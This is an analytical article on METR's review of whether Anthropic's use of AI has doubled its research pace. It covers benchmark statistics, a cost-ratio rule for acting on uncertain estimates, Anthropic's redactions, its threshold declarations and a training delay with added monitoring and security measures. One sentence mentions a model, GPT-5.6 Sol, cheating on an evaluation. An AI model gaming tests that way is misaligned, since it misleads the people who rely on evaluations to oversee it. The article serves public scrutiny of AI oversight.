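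Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. METR did its review at Anthropic's invitation.

### How METR measured the pace

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

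The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Three of the models behind this estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models.

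The unreleased models' scores continue along the steeper line, which makes it hard to believe that ability jumped once when the Mythos models arrived and then progressed at the old pace. The public data alone were compatible with that reading, as Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his commentary on METR's findings.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. As with the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of method can change the estimate as much as chance can.

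METR therefore also relied on other evidence, most of which Anthropic did not allow it to publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The true figure could be lower because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It could be higher if automation is still speeding up the research.

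### Was 1.9 high enough to act on?

If the error is roughly normal, a 95 percent interval 1.3 wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.33. A factor of 2 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the estimate of 1.9, so there is a 38 percent chance that the benchmark pace had more than doubled. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and estimating the standard deviation from the upper part alone raises that chance to 41 percent.

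By the cost-ratio rule, a developer should act on a 38 percent chance if a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, with the simplifying assumption that they all have the same error and with "at least 1.5" counted as exactly 1.5.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Chance that it exceeded 2 | Act if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
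|---|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 46% | 1.2 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 38% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 18% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | 7% | 14 |
| METR's analysis with other companies' models | 1.4 | 3.5% | 27 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act when the chance is above 4.8 percent. All of these estimates except the last are above that limit. A developer undecided between METR's two analyses could weight them equally, which would put the chance at about 21 percent, still far above the limit.

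The stricter baseline reduces the chance but doesn't change the decision. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before automation was 20 percent higher than the average METR used, the benchmark pace would have to reach 2.4 times that average. The chance that it had would be about 7 percent.

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on what the developer does when the threshold is met. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) If research keeps speeding up, Anthropic will soon need these protections anyway, so a false alarm mostly means introducing them some months early. After a miss, models that are poorly protected against theft would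 be helping to build more dangerous ones. Treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm is easy to defend for these measures, but would be harder to defend for a year-long pause.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

A confirmed doubling would meet the threshold only if automation were also a plausible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

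Whether 80 percent is enough depends on how one reads the second condition. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.72 and everything else 0.18. If automation only has to be a substantial cause of the doubling, 80 percent is enough. If AI has to double the pace by itself, the total would have to reach 2.25, because AI's 80 percent share of the 1.25 increase would then be 1.

A developer that isn't sure about the cause can include that uncertainty in the cost-ratio rule. Suppose it sees a 75 percent chance that automation is a substantial cause, whatever the exact pace. The chance that both conditions are met is then 38 percent times 75 percent, or about 29 percent, so it should act if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

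Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. Voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into answering them, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power.

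Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that the two figures are consistent. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important for finding better methods. In her simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so her final estimate is about 10 times as much labour.

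The agreement between 10 and 12 is only limited support for the model, because the result depends heavily on how much labour counts. The required factor would be about 3 to 5 if labour counted for two thirds instead of half, and 8 to 27 if it counted for one third. Nearly any answer from Anthropic's staff would therefore have fitted some version of the model. The calculation does show that individual productivity can rise a lot while the pace of the whole company rises much less.

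### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

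Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who runs the company's safety policy, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on how fast AI is progressing within Anthropic and where the company stands in relation to its policy.

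METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and warned that the public has to rely on the company's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa is more worried about the delay before outsiders learn anything. If models help to build their successors, he argues, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

The redacted evidence is important because the benchmark result alone may not convince a sceptic. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. A reader who started with an expectation of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then combined this with METR's 1.9, would arrive at an estimate of about 1.5 and only a 1.5 percent chance that the pace has doubled. That is below the 4.8 percent limit, so the reader would see no reason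 to act. Most of METR's team nevertheless ended up at about 2 after seeing evidence that this reader can't examine.

McCandlish's second reason is strong for training methods, which competitors could copy. It is much weaker for results such as a growth rate, which reveal little about how Anthropic achieved them. METR can tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind, but other outsiders can't. METR takes no payment for its work, but like an embedded evaluator, it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. A public body could judge the redactions instead.

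### The threshold and Mythos 5.2

While METR was finishing its report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. That week, Cotra pointed to the company's statement in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, the day after METR published its report, she concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

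Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and concluded in the system card that the model had not met the threshold. A day later it amended the prospectus again and, as Zinner reported, declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected.

These seemingly contradictory statements can both be true. The system card describes what one model has done, while the threshold can also be met by progress that Anthropic expects, including from models it hasn't released or even trained. Suppose the company's pace of progress is 1.8 times the baseline with Mythos 5.2, and it expects 2.2 times once stronger internal models are in use. Anthropic could then correctly say both that Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace of progress and that the threshold has been met.

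Counting expected progress has the same effect as a safety margin, because the threshold is met before anyone measures a doubling. But expected progress is a forecast, and outsiders find forecasts hard to check. Someone who read only the system card could also think that the company was still under its threshold. Anthropic could prevent this by stating in each card whether the model has met the threshold and whether the company has.

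It is hard to say which way Anthropic's commercial interests pushed this decision. A company usually has a reason to deny crossing a threshold. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the October filing, describes a business plan centered on having AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who believe in this plan may regard crossing the threshold as good news.

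### What Anthropic did next

On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

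Amodei described several other measures:

- Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, after dozens who had moved earlier.
- It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- It has postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited the internal use of another while it tested it.
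- It will experiment with a 14-day wait before newly trained models that advance its capabilities may help to develop more powerful ones, as IANS reports in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

Amodei said the delay was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred. He presented it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. Better protection against theft is also among the measures Anthropic planned to have in place by the time it met the threshold. But this overlap doesn't show that the company delayed training because it had declared the threshold met 20 days earlier.

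The policy also does not seem to have required the delay. It commits Anthropic to delaying a model over this threshold only while the company has a clear lead, and Amodei notes that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, in which he found no willingness to slow down alone.

The delay affects only one part of the research, however. Smaller projects continue, and Anthropic's existing models still work on their successors. The 14-day wait before a new model may contribute addresses that work more directly. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in about three months, or roughly one every month or two, so the wait takes up between a quarter and half of the time between models. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. At the recent pace, Anthropic would usually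 have finished training at least one newer model before the first was allowed to contribute.
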